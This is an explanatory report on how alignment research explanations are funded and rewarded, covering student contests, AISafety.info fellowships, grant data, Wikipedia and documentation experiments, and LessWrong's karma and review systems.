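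The editors expected most articles of this kind to be self-published, and their template made this fairly easy. They pointed to the researcher David Ha, who had used it with collaborators to publish articles, each on its own website. Like the journal, such a site has the advantage of not belonging to any one author's blog. The editors also imagined a "Distill Arxiv", a version of arXiv for interactive articles.

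Oderinwale's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found no successor to Distill, though ICLR's blog post track does a small part of its job. Oderinwale argues that self-published articles lose some of what the journal provided. Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs in scholarly journals, so web pages are harder to find and cite, and registering a DOI involves fees and upkeep that put off individuals. arXiv's 2025 rule also makes it harder to post a review there without a journal's approval. An explanation published only as a website now has about the same formal standing as it had before Distill.

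Distill's style has lasted best where a company pays for it. Olah went on to help found Anthropic, whose interpretability researchers study the inner workings of AI models and publish long, heavily illustrated articles on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Pollock (2025) lists the site beside Distill in a note on presenting research on the web. The site shows that researchers will explain their own results this way when their employer values it. But because its writers are salaried and mostly cover their own work, it doesn't offer a career to independent distillers.

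Each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. To reduce this effort, Oderinwale suggests building a stock of interactive diagrams that other authors could cite and embed in their own work. Someone would first have to make the diagrams, which is the same unpaid labour that wore out Distill's editors. AI models that write code have since made the web development much easier, though somebody still has to decide what a diagram should show. If effort and design skill were the main obstacle, good interactive explanations should now be appearing much more often than in 2021, including from authors with no design training, whereas little should have changed if the problem was credit.

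## Prizes, fellowships and grants for alignment distillation

Distill gave its authors a respectable venue but did not pay them. Since 2022, several alignment programmes have paid people to explain research without offering them a formal publication. These programmes found willing writers fairly easily, but seldom checked whether the explanations helped anyone.

### A contest for students

In spring 2022, soon after Wentworth's call for distillers, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley announced a contest open to students at any university. The rules in EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* required entrants to choose a text on alignment, say which parts needed a clearer explanation, and write that explanation with a new example or application. The recommended texts included *Risks from Learned Optimization* and several of Wentworth's posts.

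Five judges who worked in alignment marked the entries, and two of them read each one. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They also gave an overall mark out of ten without regard to these criteria, and could add points for any strength the criteria missed. The organiser then divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This keeps an entry from losing out because its judge was strict, but if a judge happens to draw the best entries, their adjusted scores will be too low.

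Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked them on each of their two adjusted scores and added the ranks, so an entry ranked third and eighth (a total of 11) would place above one ranked first and twelfth (13).

Students from 26 universities submitted 48 valid entries, and 17 won prizes. The winner received $2,500, the runner-up $1,250, six others $500 each and nine others $250 each. The prizes totaled $9,000, or about $190 per entry. If an entry took 20 hours, the average entrant earned around $9 an hour, so most entrants probably took part for other reasons, such as interest in the subject or hope of attracting attention.

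The organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and other people spent about 70 on advertising, fundraising and judging, for a total of 130 to 150 hours, or about three per entry. The organiser advised others to allow more time for judging than they expect to need. The contest did choose winners, whereas the organisers of Distill's prize seem never to have done so.

The organiser mainly valued the contest as a way to recruit people, and thought the time was well spent if a few more people went into AI safety as a result. Most of the five Berkeley entrants had no previous contact with the group, and one of these newcomers won $500. A couple of them later joined its reading groups or attended its socials. Other people asked for the winners' names so they could invite them to events.

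The organiser also asked Wentworth for feedback. The winner, Adam Khoja, had explained Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, a research programme on what kinds of agent tend to emerge from selection processes such as evolution or training. Wentworth mentored for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and he judged Khoja to be at about the right level for it. But he was assessing Khoja as a potential researcher, and an explanation can show its writer's ability without being much use to readers.

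There is very little evidence about whether the texts were useful. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found them helpful, as did a couple of other people. The organiser did not say how many people read them or whether any researcher relied on them. This fits the contest's three aims, which were to attract new students, engage those already interested, and "potentially" produce useful distillations.

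When the contest opened, a commenter worried that students would write explanations that looked good but contained subtle mistakes only someone in the field would catch. The organiser's answer was to use judges from the field. Another commenter wanted to pay for every entry above a certain standard, to reduce uncertainty for writers. The organiser could not think of a standard that would track quality without making everyone write the same way. A funder who wants to pay distillers a fixed price per explanation has the same problem.

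### Prizes for exposition in mathematics

Mathematicians have given prizes for exposition since at least 1925, when the Mathematical Association of America first awarded its Chauvenet Prize for an outstanding expository article. The American Mathematical Society gives a Steele Prize for exposition, which often goes to the author of a well-known book. Both prizes are prestigious, though the sums are small.

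These committees judge work that is already in print, so they can consider how readers have responded to it. Jean-Pierre Serre received the Steele Prize in 1995 for *A Course in Arithmetic*, more than twenty years after the book came out. Such a prize is easier to award well than a contest for new essays, but it gives people a much weaker reason to write, because an author has to do the work many years in advance and can't count on winning. Serre had won a Fields Medal in 1954 and held a chair in Paris for decades, so he did not need the prize to make a living.

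The prizes do not seem to have given exposition the same standing as research, since Sussman still counts it among mathematicians' "second-class" activities, though its standing might be lower without them. A similar prize in alignment could go to the explanation that researchers had used most over the previous few years. The judges would have to find out which explanations researchers use, which the Berkeley contest did not do.

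### The AISafety.info fellowships

Rob Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, also started AISafety.info, or Stampy, a website of short answers to questions about existential risk from AI. In early 2023, it offered up to five people a fellowship of $2,500 a month for three months of full-time writing and editing. When asked, a team member said that the fellowship was not inspired by two 2022 competitions, one for short arguments about AI safety and one for public materials, and that those competitions had lacked a clear outlet for what people wrote. The fellows' work would go straight onto an existing site.

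Applicants wrote or improved answers, commented on each other's drafts, and helped to run the project, and the team chose fellows based on this work. This is a sensible way to recognise good explainers, although it requires unpaid work from everyone who applies. For a second fellowship, from July to October 2023, the team planned at least five places at the same pay. It chose fellows mainly through a three-day "write-a-thon" in June, with $2,200 in prizes, including $200 for one serious entry picked at random. The organisers asked for one person to take charge of each article, because joint work makes it harder to assign credit.

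Stipends for a round of five fellows cost $37,500. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on 16 months of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, lists $54,962 to Miles in March 2023 for additional fellows. AI Safety Info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* puts the team's total funding for the fellowships at about $100,000, including $46,000 from another donor, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens.

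By October 2023, after both rounds, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft. Dividing the $100,000 by 280 gives about $360 per answer, which is probably too low for a new answer because volunteers had written some of them before anyone was paid. A post by markov (2023), in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, links to 14 new answers from July 2023, when five fellows would have cost $12,500, or about $890 per answer. That is probably too high, because the fellows also spent much of the month improving old answers. A cost between these two figures seems plausible for a short introductory answer, but a guide to difficult theory would cost far more.

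In August 2023, one team member reported about 20,000 unique visitors a month, and another called traffic "pretty low". A few weeks later, the count for the previous 30 days was 15,000. If that many people visited every month for a year, $100,000 would come to about 56 cents per visitor. If a visitor's time is worth $30 an hour, saving them a little over a minute would cover that amount. But a visitor may leave at once, or misunderstand an answer. When someone asked how many visitors went on to get involved in AI safety, two team members replied, but neither gave a figure.

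The site depended on unpaid specialists for at least some of its accuracy, since readers sometimes caught problems that the paid writers had missed. Under the July post, AI Safety Info (2023), one reader pointed out that the answer about the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, left out the technical approach the center had worked on for about a year. Another disputed an answer's definition of "power" in a set of theorems on whether AI systems tend to seek it. The answer's author defended the definition, and after several long comments the reader concluded that they mostly agreed, apart from terminology, and offered to add a caveat.

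The project has had less money since. Lightspeed Grants offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay software developers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains about 15 projects, including AISafety.info. That grant paid for digital infrastructure, not for writing. In its undated appeal *Keep Stampy Alive*, AI Safety Info wrote that it had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was down to a "skeleton crew". It was seeking $40,000 and had raised $395, enough for about two days. Its plans had shifted towards a chatbot and videos, although it still hoped to write more articles. The site was still growing in February 2026, when Alignment Research Feed listed a new answer about representation theorems, which show when a person's preferences can be described by numbers.

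Miles is one of the best-known explainers in alignment, yet his project nearly shut down over a fairly small sum. This is some evidence that a lack of skilled writers is not the only reason good explanations are scarce. The evidence is weak because few alignment projects rely on small public donations, and larger funders may have had doubts about this site. Chatbots can now answer most of a beginner's questions, so a funder could reasonably value a set of introductory answers less than in 2023.

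### How the pay compares with research pay

At 40 hours a week, an AISafety.info fellow earned about $14 an hour. The month Miles received his grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months of research. That is $8,000 a month, more than three times a fellow's pay. Several other grants in Bergal and colleagues' list paid for explaining or reviewing research, which allows a wider comparison.

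| Who | Work | Grant | Length | Monthly pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info fellow | Writing and editing short answers | $7,500 | 3 months | $2,500 |
| Liam Carroll | Blog posts synthesising a mathematical theory of learning | $8,000 | 6 weeks | $5,800 |
| David Udell | Distillation and conceptual research with one team | $100,000 | 1 year | $8,300 |
| Gergely Szucs | An overview of alignment research, then contributing to it | $70,000 | 6 months | $11,700 |
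| Sam Marks and two others | Reviewing alignment research agendas | $26,000 | 3 weeks | $12,500 |
| Matt MacDermott | Research | $24,000 | 3 months | $8,000 |
| Rusheb Shah | Learning technical AI safety | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,300 |
| John Wentworth | Research | $180,000 | 1 year | $15,000 |

The last column is approximate, because some grants may have covered expenses as well as pay. People who reviewed alignment research for a few weeks or months earned as much as many researchers, or more, so the table does not show that funders consistently pay distillers badly. The AISafety.info fellows earned the least in the table, less than a third of what Shah received for learning the subject.

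The fund's method of setting stipends explains much of this. Its managers commonly offered about 70% of what they thought a person would earn for similar work in industry. They wanted to keep talented people from leaving for companies without attracting applicants who were only after money. Pay therefore depends on a person's other options rather than on how useful the work is. The project set its fellows' stipend at $2,500 a month, which is 70% of an industry salary of about $43,000 a year. Someone who could earn $150,000 as an engineer would have to give up four-fifths of it to become a fellow. The fellowship may have suited people who cared a great deal about the cause or, since the work was remote, people in countries with lower wages.

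People who could distil could also get research funding. Callum McDougall won $500 in the Berkeley contest. In May 2022, the month the contest closed, the fund awarded McDougall and two others $125,000 for research on modularity, the tendency of neural networks to divide into separate parts. Someone with both options would need a strong preference for explaining to choose distillation.

The gap remains in 2026. The alignment research fellowship run by the company AE Studio and the AI Alignment Foundation offered six fellows $12,000 each for eight weeks starting in September. That is $1,500 a week, about 2.6 times what the 2023 distillation fellows were paid, before allowing for inflation. The research fellows also get free computing power and a research manager who works with their team daily. Each team works towards a LessWrong post, and a paper if the results justify one.

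Some research fellowships also pay fellows to write explanations. Dovetail, a small group working on the mathematical theory of agents, used a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to hire four fellows at $25 an hour from late 2024. By mid-February 2025, they had worked about 1,000 hours and written eight posts. Four were explainers, two reported small original results, and two gave opinions. Wages came to about $3,000 per post, several times the cost of an AISafety.info answer, for longer work on harder material.

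Dovetail's founder encouraged fellows to write explainers partly because most research is poorly explained, and saw no real correlation between getting good results and communicating them well. Writing an explainer also shows new researchers exactly where their understanding stops, and they have to read the papers anyway. The founder accepted that this took time away from new results and that the fellowship had produced no papers. Papers were probably unlikely anyway, because the theory takes more than three months to learn and extend. An employer can therefore get explanations from fellows who are still learning, probably without losing much new research.

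Research programmes also follow up on their participants more than distillation programmes do. MATS (formerly SERI MATS) surveyed scholars from a 2024 extension of its programme about five months after it ended. Of these, 75% had published results in some form, and conferences had accepted 57% of those. Conference acceptance doesn't show that anyone used the research either, but it at least means that reviewers read it. A distillation fellowship has no equally simple measure of success, which makes it harder to defend to a funder.

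### What funders support

Wentworth recommended the Long-Term Future Fund to new distillers as a source of grants. Bergal and colleagues list 327 of the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, worth about $13 million. Eight of those with public descriptions clearly paid for explaining or reviewing alignment or AI governance research for people in or entering the field. They include the five distillation grants in the table, $14,600 for a course teaching newcomers to distil papers, $23,544 for a podcast, and $69,940 for distillation and coordination in AI governance. The eight grants total about $367,000, or 3% of the money. The figure is rough because some of these grants also paid for research and some recipients asked the fund not to describe theirs. It excludes work for the general public, such as $50,000 for a book and $100,000 for a video game about why an AI might resist being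 switched off.

The report gives reasons for only one of the eight, the podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews alignment researchers. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought that informal conversation reveals why researchers did the work and how confident they are in each conclusion, which published papers often leave out. She had found some researchers' talks easier to understand than their papers. Filan had included survey data on how listeners rated the podcast against other resources, but Bergal was already inclined to fund it and did not look at the data closely, so they had little effect on the decision.

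A good explanation of a research programme can be worth its cost to a funder if it improves a single grant decision. In the same report, Oliver Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment, although he had engaged little with its central ideas. The work was dense, and he had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He had heard that Filan's podcast episode with Kosoy was a better introduction than earlier material, but it came out after he had evaluated the grant. The podcast's grant, which covered 12 episodes, was less than a quarter the size of Kosoy's.

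The report covers only the grants that the fund made, so it gives no reasons for turning distillers down. Money did become tighter, and the fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. By its own estimate, it would not have made 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standard. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced in 2026 that the fund would close, contains a possible reason for the neglect of distillation. The fund's departing head wrote that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without years of experience in it, which makes it hard to become confident in promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". The remark was about grants in general, but it would apply to distillation too.

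EA Funds, which ran the old fund, launched its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026 with about $1 million. The new fund's managers expect far more philanthropic money to reach AI safety soon and argue that the field lacks organisations able to spend it, so they want to back new projects and founders. EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund* lists training, infrastructure, technical research, policy analysis, forecasting and advocacy, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but does not mention reviews or explainers. A distiller could apply under training or infrastructure, but would have to present the work as a new project.

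Distillers have other sources of funding in 2026. Most of the old fund's remaining $3.7 million will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started, which is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators there rank projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow. Individuals can apply, so a distiller needs to convince only a few evaluators whom donors trust. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also describes a training organisation that began making fast grants for individuals and new projects in 2026. Coefficient Giving's support for Arb Research's yearly review shows that a large funder will pay for synthesis when it covers the whole field.

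Funders who prefer new projects can pay for a first set of explanations but are less suited to keeping them up to date. AISafety.info usually spends $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year, so one of the new fund's larger typical grants would keep it running for about a year. After that, its answers would still need correcting as the research changes, but the project would no longer be new.

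## Experiments and surveys on Wikipedia and software documentation

None of the alignment prizes and fellowships picked recipients at random, so it is unclear which explanations people would have written anyway. Outside alignment, researchers have run randomised experiments on Wikipedia, where volunteers explain existing knowledge to a huge readership. Software documentation has similar problems, but the evidence there comes mostly from surveys.

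### Awards for new editors

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested whether recognition alone would keep new volunteers working on the German-language Wikipedia. Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus listed the people who had made their first edit to an article the month before. Removing vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed left about 370 people each month. A random 150 of them received an award called "Edelweiss with Star", which consisted of a picture and message on their personal discussion page and their username on an official list.

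Winners learned that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, but not that they had been chosen by lottery. The award carried no money, and it could not help their careers either, because most people edit Wikipedia under pseudonyms. Gallus then compared the 1,617 winners with 2,390 similar newcomers who had not received the award.

| Share of newcomers who were | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
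| Active in any way, first month | 42% | 35% |
| Editing articles, first month | 36% | 32% |
| Active on discussion pages, first month | 19% | 13% |
| Active in any way, first quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Active in any way, fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Active in any way, fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

Only the last of these differences is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra activity was not very useful, because winners were more likely to edit their own pages, for example to reply to the message. Without those edits, the first-month gap falls from seven percentage points to five. Counting only edits to articles, it is four points, so about 25 awards kept one extra person editing articles the next month. The later figures are harder to interpret because a committee gave some winners further awards during the first two quarters and did not choose those winners at random.

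Gallus also warned against making too much of one surprising result. If only one in ten ideas of this kind is true, a significant result from a large experiment still leaves about a 31% chance that the idea is false. A few independent replications would greatly reduce that chance.

The experiment suggests that recognition can help even when it takes little effort to give. Alignment researchers mostly complain about jobs and academic credit, but here a message from strangers that offered neither made people more likely to come back. The experiment did not measure how well they wrote, though. An edit can be as small as correcting a date, while a good explanation of a difficult theorem can take weeks. The recipients were also all beginners, and alignment already has plenty of distillations by beginners.

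### Invitations to academic economists

An experiment on experts comes closer to the kind of explanation that theory predicts will be scarcest. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2016, researchers emailed 3,974 economists, each with at least five papers in an online index of economics research. The emails asked them to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on Wikipedia articles in their field. Those who agreed received a short list of articles. A web page showed each article beside a comment box, so nobody had to learn how to edit Wikipedia.

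Chen and colleagues randomly varied the email in two ways. Every version said that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and half also said that the chosen articles got more than 1,000. Separately, a third of the economists read nothing about citations, a third read that the articles might cite their research, and a third read this along with a promise of public thanks on a Wikipedia page.

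Among economists who opened the plainest email, 45% said yes, compared with 51% for the most successful version, which mentioned both citations and the 1,000 views. In the paper's online companion, Chen and colleagues show that this gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. More importantly, no version significantly affected what the economists then wrote.

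| Stage | Economists |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues sent the first email | 3,974 |
| Opened it | 3,346 |
| Said yes | 1,603 |
| Opened the second email, with the list of articles | 1,513 |
| Commented on at least one article | 512 |

Only about a third of those who said yes, or 13% of everyone on the mailing list, wrote any comments. They wrote 1,188 in total. Wikipedia's editors had worked 114 of these into articles by December 2019, according to a 2020 draft of the paper by Chen and colleagues.

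The draft presented recognition more favorably than the published version does. It reported that economists who had read the promise of public thanks wrote better comments. But it compared only people who commented, and the emails may have changed who did. The advantage disappears when the online companion counts everyone who wrote nothing as a zero.

It is also unclear what the message about citations tested. The draft treats it as a personal benefit, since a citation on Wikipedia brings an economist readers, while the published paper treats it as a sign that the article matches the economist's expertise. Economists could have taken it either way, so even the small rise in willingness is weak evidence that credit persuades experts.

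The fit between the article and the economist's own work seemed to matter. Chen and colleagues measured fit by how much the article's wording overlapped with the abstracts of the economist's papers. Among economists who had agreed to help, a fit one standard deviation closer was associated with comments that were about 18% longer and also better. The researchers did not assign fit at random, so part of this association may reflect other differences between economists or articles.

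In these two experiments, beginners responded to recognition and experts did not, which suggests that difficulty is the likelier obstacle. But the reward offered to the economists was very small. Chen and colleagues froze the page of public thanks during the experiment so that everyone would see the same version, and new contributors therefore did not see their own names on it. Credit toward promotion would be a much stronger incentive, and nobody has tested it.

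The more useful result for anyone planning a distillation project is that nearly half the economists agreed to a plain request for a small task in their own field. In an earlier attempt by two members of the same team, only 2% of 9,532 psychologists agreed to review Wikipedia articles, though the two studies differed in several ways. Experts may be much more willing to correct an explanation than to write one. AISafety.info could send each new answer to the two or three researchers whose papers it covers and ask for 15 minutes of comments, instead of waiting for specialists to notice mistakes. If they respond as the economists did, about one in eight will send comments.

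### Whether explanations change research

The case for rewarding distillation assumes that explanations help research. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested a version of this assumption in chemistry. Thompson and Hanley found that Wikipedia covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics in textbooks and course outlines from leading universities, but only 47% of the master's-level topics. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on missing graduate topics for $100 each. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half of the articles and withheld the rest.

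Thompson and Hanley scored how closely the wording of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals matched each of the 43 articles, giving more weight to rare words. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period starting three months after it. The delay gave chemists time to read the articles and publish.

Papers became slightly less similar to the articles that Thompson and Hanley had withheld, because research moves on to other topics. Relative to that decline, their similarity to the uploaded articles rose by about 2% of the starting level. The effect was strongest in introductions and about half as large in methods sections, so chemists seem to have used the articles mainly to describe the background to their work. Three to nine months may also be too short for an article to change which experiments people run.

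Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They assumed that the effect was confined to the 4% of papers most similar to the article, where they found about 7% more papers than expected. That excess came to 41 papers from Elsevier, which they scaled up using Elsevier's 16% market share. The estimate is rough, and "influence" here means only a shift in wording, so chemists may have picked up an article's phrases without understanding anything better.

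Even so, this is the best evidence that a short explanation of known results can affect what researchers write. The articles averaged only about 240 words, and at $100 each they were much cheaper than AISafety.info's answers. In a separate comparison without random assignment, a new Wikipedia article had roughly half the effect of a journal review article, but the estimate for review articles was too noisy to rely on.

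The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations with few readers. The uploaded articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month, partly because editors merged some of them into existing pages. Thompson and Hanley ran a second round with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical methods economists use. Those pages averaged under 150 views a month, and the round was too small to detect any effect. An explanation of one strand of alignment theory is probably closer in readership to the econometrics articles than to the chemistry ones. It might still matter a great deal to its few readers, but an experiment of this kind would not detect that.

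#### Who gained the credit

Each new article cited two or three research papers, so when Thompson and Hanley randomised which articles to upload, they also randomised which papers were cited on Wikipedia. Over the next two years, papers cited in the uploaded articles collected 91% more citations than papers cited in the articles they held back. The study covered only 107 papers, and the result depends on the statistical method. A simpler method gave a gain of about 24%, which could be due to chance.

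If the gain is real, Wikipedia has the opposite effect to the prestigious reviews that McMahan and McFarland studied, which usually drew citations away from the papers they covered. This is probably because researchers can cite a review instead of the original paper but seldom cite an encyclopedia. Thompson and Hanley mention a 2016 count in which only 0.01% of scientific papers cited Wikipedia directly, and universities tell students not to cite it. Chemists who learned something from one of the new articles would therefore have cited the paper behind it, whether or not they had read that paper.

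Blog posts probably work more like Wikipedia than like reviews. If so, a distiller is unlikely to reduce the original researcher's citations and may even increase them, but receives none. Citation counts could therefore miss most of the good a distiller does.

### Who writes software documentation

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, depends heavily on volunteers who choose their own tasks. In 2017, the code-hosting company GitHub ran the Open Source Survey, which covered more than 5,500 people from over 3,800 projects on its site and another 500 from elsewhere, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Of the respondents, 93% had encountered incomplete or outdated documentation, but 60% of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation.

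The figures look like the free riding that economists expect with public goods, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Almost any regular user of software will have met a bad manual, so the 93% does not show how serious the problem is. If 60% of contributors rarely or never write documentation, the other 40% do so at least sometimes, and that might be enough for a project if they write well. The survey counted complaints and habits but did not cover why people avoided the work.

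For *The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation in Data Analytics* (2018), Geiger and colleagues observed and interviewed people who build free tools for analysing data. Most interviewees enjoyed writing documentation less than writing code. Their willingness to do it depended partly on how much credit they expected for it, compared with adding features or fixing bugs. The work also included reviewing other people's text, keeping it up to date and organising it, and these tasks took different skills.

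Both explanations for scarce distillation, that it is poorly rewarded and that it is difficult, therefore seem to apply here. Interviews cannot show which matters more, and people may find it easier to blame a lack of credit than a lack of ability.

Some groups have tried paying for documentation. Open Collective's *June 2017 News* (2017) responded to GitHub's survey by arguing that "a little funding can help a lot", though Open Collective is a platform for funding open-source projects and so had an interest in saying this. Google's Season of Docs, which began in 2019, paid technical writers to work with open-source projects. Google later gave the money to the projects, which hired the writers themselves and then had to report on the results.

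A writer who joins a project for a few months and works with the people who built it is close to Wentworth's adjunct distiller. Both projects and writers came forward for the scheme, which shows that the arrangement is practical. The scheme can't show how much the money improved the documentation, because projects had to apply. Those that took part already cared about their documentation, and some might have improved it anyway.

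### Measuring a shortage

*Underproduction* (Champion and Hill, 2021) proposes a way to find where shortages of volunteer work on software are worst. It defines underproduction as a mismatch between the work volunteers supply and the needs of the people who rely on it. The method ranks software packages by importance, judged by how many people install them, and by quality, judged by how quickly volunteers resolve bugs. A package that ranks much higher on importance than on quality is underproduced.

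They applied this to Debian, a free operating system made up of separate packages. In data on 21,902 packages and 461,656 bugs, they found widespread underproduction among packages that many people had installed. Volunteers had chosen tasks for their own reasons, which did not always match what users needed.

The same method would work for explanations. In this invented example, an evaluator ranks four ideas by how many researchers rely on them and how good their best explanations are.

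| Idea | Importance rank | Quality rank | Quality rank minus importance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 |

A funder who can pay for one explanation should look at idea A first, because it is the most important and the worst explained. Idea C is already explained better than its importance warrants, perhaps because it is fun to write about.

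The differences in the last column always add up to zero, so this method can show only which explanations are scarce compared with others. It would give the same table if every explanation became ten times better or worse. It therefore cannot test whether alignment as a whole produces too little distillation, but it could test the narrower prediction that explanations are scarcest for difficult ideas with a small audience of specialists.

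Alignment also lacks the records that made the Debian study possible. Nobody logs where readers misunderstand an explanation, and page views do not show who relies on an idea. The questions readers post under an explanation, and how long they go unanswered, might be a rough substitute for bug reports. Importance is harder to measure, but a survey could ask researchers which ideas they needed in the past year and which of those they struggled to learn.

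### Where documentation and distillation differ

People who write documentation or distillations often go unpaid, and their readers mostly give nothing back. But companies gain directly from documentation. GitHub's *Creating documentation to support developers* reports that developers see about a 50% productivity boost when documentation is easy to find, both at companies and in open-source projects. The true gain may be smaller, since GitHub sells tools to these developers and teams with good documentation probably do other things well too. Still, a company whose programmers use a tool every day can recover the cost of documenting it, even if many outsiders read the documentation for free.

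A few employers may be in the same position with distillation. In the earlier worked example, an explanation saved more time than it took once it had 27 readers. An AI company with 30 employees who need to learn the same theory would save time by paying one of them to explain it. But most potential readers of alignment explanations work independently or at small non-profits and universities, where no single employer has 27 of them. A company would also choose topics its own staff need, and it could keep the explanation private.

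Missing documentation is usually easier to notice than a missing explanation. A programmer who cannot install a package knows that something is wrong and can complain to its developers. A researcher who misreads an alignment argument may never find out, or may decide that the argument is bad. Such readers don't ask for a better explanation, so the people who could write one don't know it is needed, and low demand for explanations on a forum is poor evidence that people do not need them. Software flaws can also be hard to notice. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024) points out that flaws deep in the supply chain can go unnoticed until something breaks.

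Documentation is also easier to check for accuracy than distillation. Anyone can run the example in a manual to see whether it works, but checking an explanation of a theory takes someone who already understands the theory. This difference matters more now that AI models can draft a manual from a program's code, which they could not do when GitHub ran its survey. If people left documentation unwritten mainly because they disliked writing it, open-source manuals should now be improving quickly. Distillation would improve more slowly, because someone who dislikes writing can have a model draft the explanation but still has to find an expert willing to check it.

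## How alignment forums reward explanatory posts

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum don't require posts to report new results, so an explanation of someone else's work can earn the same recognition as original research. Posts earn karma from readers' votes, moderators can curate them for wider promotion, and an annual review selects the best posts from an earlier year. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. LessWrong's tag page for distillation describes making ideas easier for newcomers to learn as part of a good intellectual pipeline.

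### Karma

According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote should mean that the reader wants to see more posts like this one. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, which is the total from everything they have written. Readers click once for a normal vote and hold down the button for a strong vote. jimrandomh and other contributors list how many points each vote adds.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
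|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A post's karma depends heavily on how many people read it. Suppose 30 specialists read an explanation of a difficult theory, and 20 of them give it normal votes worth 2 points each, for a total of 40. If 1,000 members with the same voting power read an essay and one in five gave it a normal vote, it would get 400 points. Even if five of the 20 specialists used strong votes worth 9 points each, the explanation would get only 75. The home page widens the gap because posts with more karma stay near the top for longer.

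The EA Forum also scores posts by karma. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* pointed out that if all votes carry equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The second post probably pleased nearly all its intended readers, and a careful explanation for specialists is likely to get a similar pattern of votes.

The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma score, which LessWrong displays beside an omega symbol. Only people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can change it, so it is a better guide than LessWrong karma to what alignment researchers think. But because it is a total of votes, it still favours posts with more readers.

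Nobody seems to have systematically compared the karma that explanatory and original posts receive, but individual explanations have done well. Among LessWrong's posts from December 2024, an illustrated summary of a paper on agents and causal models had 67 points, compared with 71 for a technical post on how language models represent features and 78 for a post presenting new research on jailbreaking. In December 2025, an overview of AI in 2025 ranked sixth on LessWrong for the month with 246 points, though the top post, a personal essay by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had 491.

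### Curation

LessWrong's moderators curate about three posts a week, choosing those they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. They consider only "Frontpage" posts, which must be relevant to the site's main interests, be unlikely to become outdated quickly, and try to explain rather than persuade. Novelty is not among these criteria, and several of them suit distillation.

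Curated posts go out by email to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Over half of them typically opened each message. A distiller whose post reached even a tenth of them would have far more readers than most alignment theory gets.

Moderators choose which posts to curate, so they can pick one without a high score if its audience is small. They have less reason to do this when curated posts go to thousands of subscribers, few of whom could follow a guide to one strand of alignment theory. They curate only three posts a week, about 3% of what members publish, so an author can't count on being chosen.

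### The annual review

Each winter, LessWrong members vote on posts from the previous calendar year, so posts are one to two years old when the results come out. The delay should help explanations, because it gives readers time to find out which ones they keep returning to. Raemon, who organised the review of 2023's posts, wrote in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024) that one purpose of the review is to reward "more timeless and important content".

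The review has three stages. Members first spend two weeks nominating posts, and any post with two positive votes goes forward. People then review the nominees for four weeks, and a post needs at least one review to reach the two-week final vote. A specialised explanation can therefore get through the early stages with support from only a few people.

In the final vote, each member has 500 points to allocate. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45. Anyone who votes on eleven posts or fewer can give all of them strength 9, so a reader who remembers only a few helpful explanations can support them fully. The organisers then multiply each vote by the member's strong-vote power, so a vote from someone with 100,000 karma counts about twice as much as the same vote from someone with 1,000.

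The rules also prevent some of the people whom explanations help most from voting. In the review of 2023's posts, only people who opened their accounts before 2023 could vote. Someone who joined in 2023 and learned alignment from that year's explanations could not vote, although they could write a review saying how a post had helped them.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (RobertM, 2026) gives the most recent results. Members published 4,826 posts in 2024, of which 671 were nominated and 196 passed the review stage. The top 50, about 1% of all posts, won. There were 363 voters.

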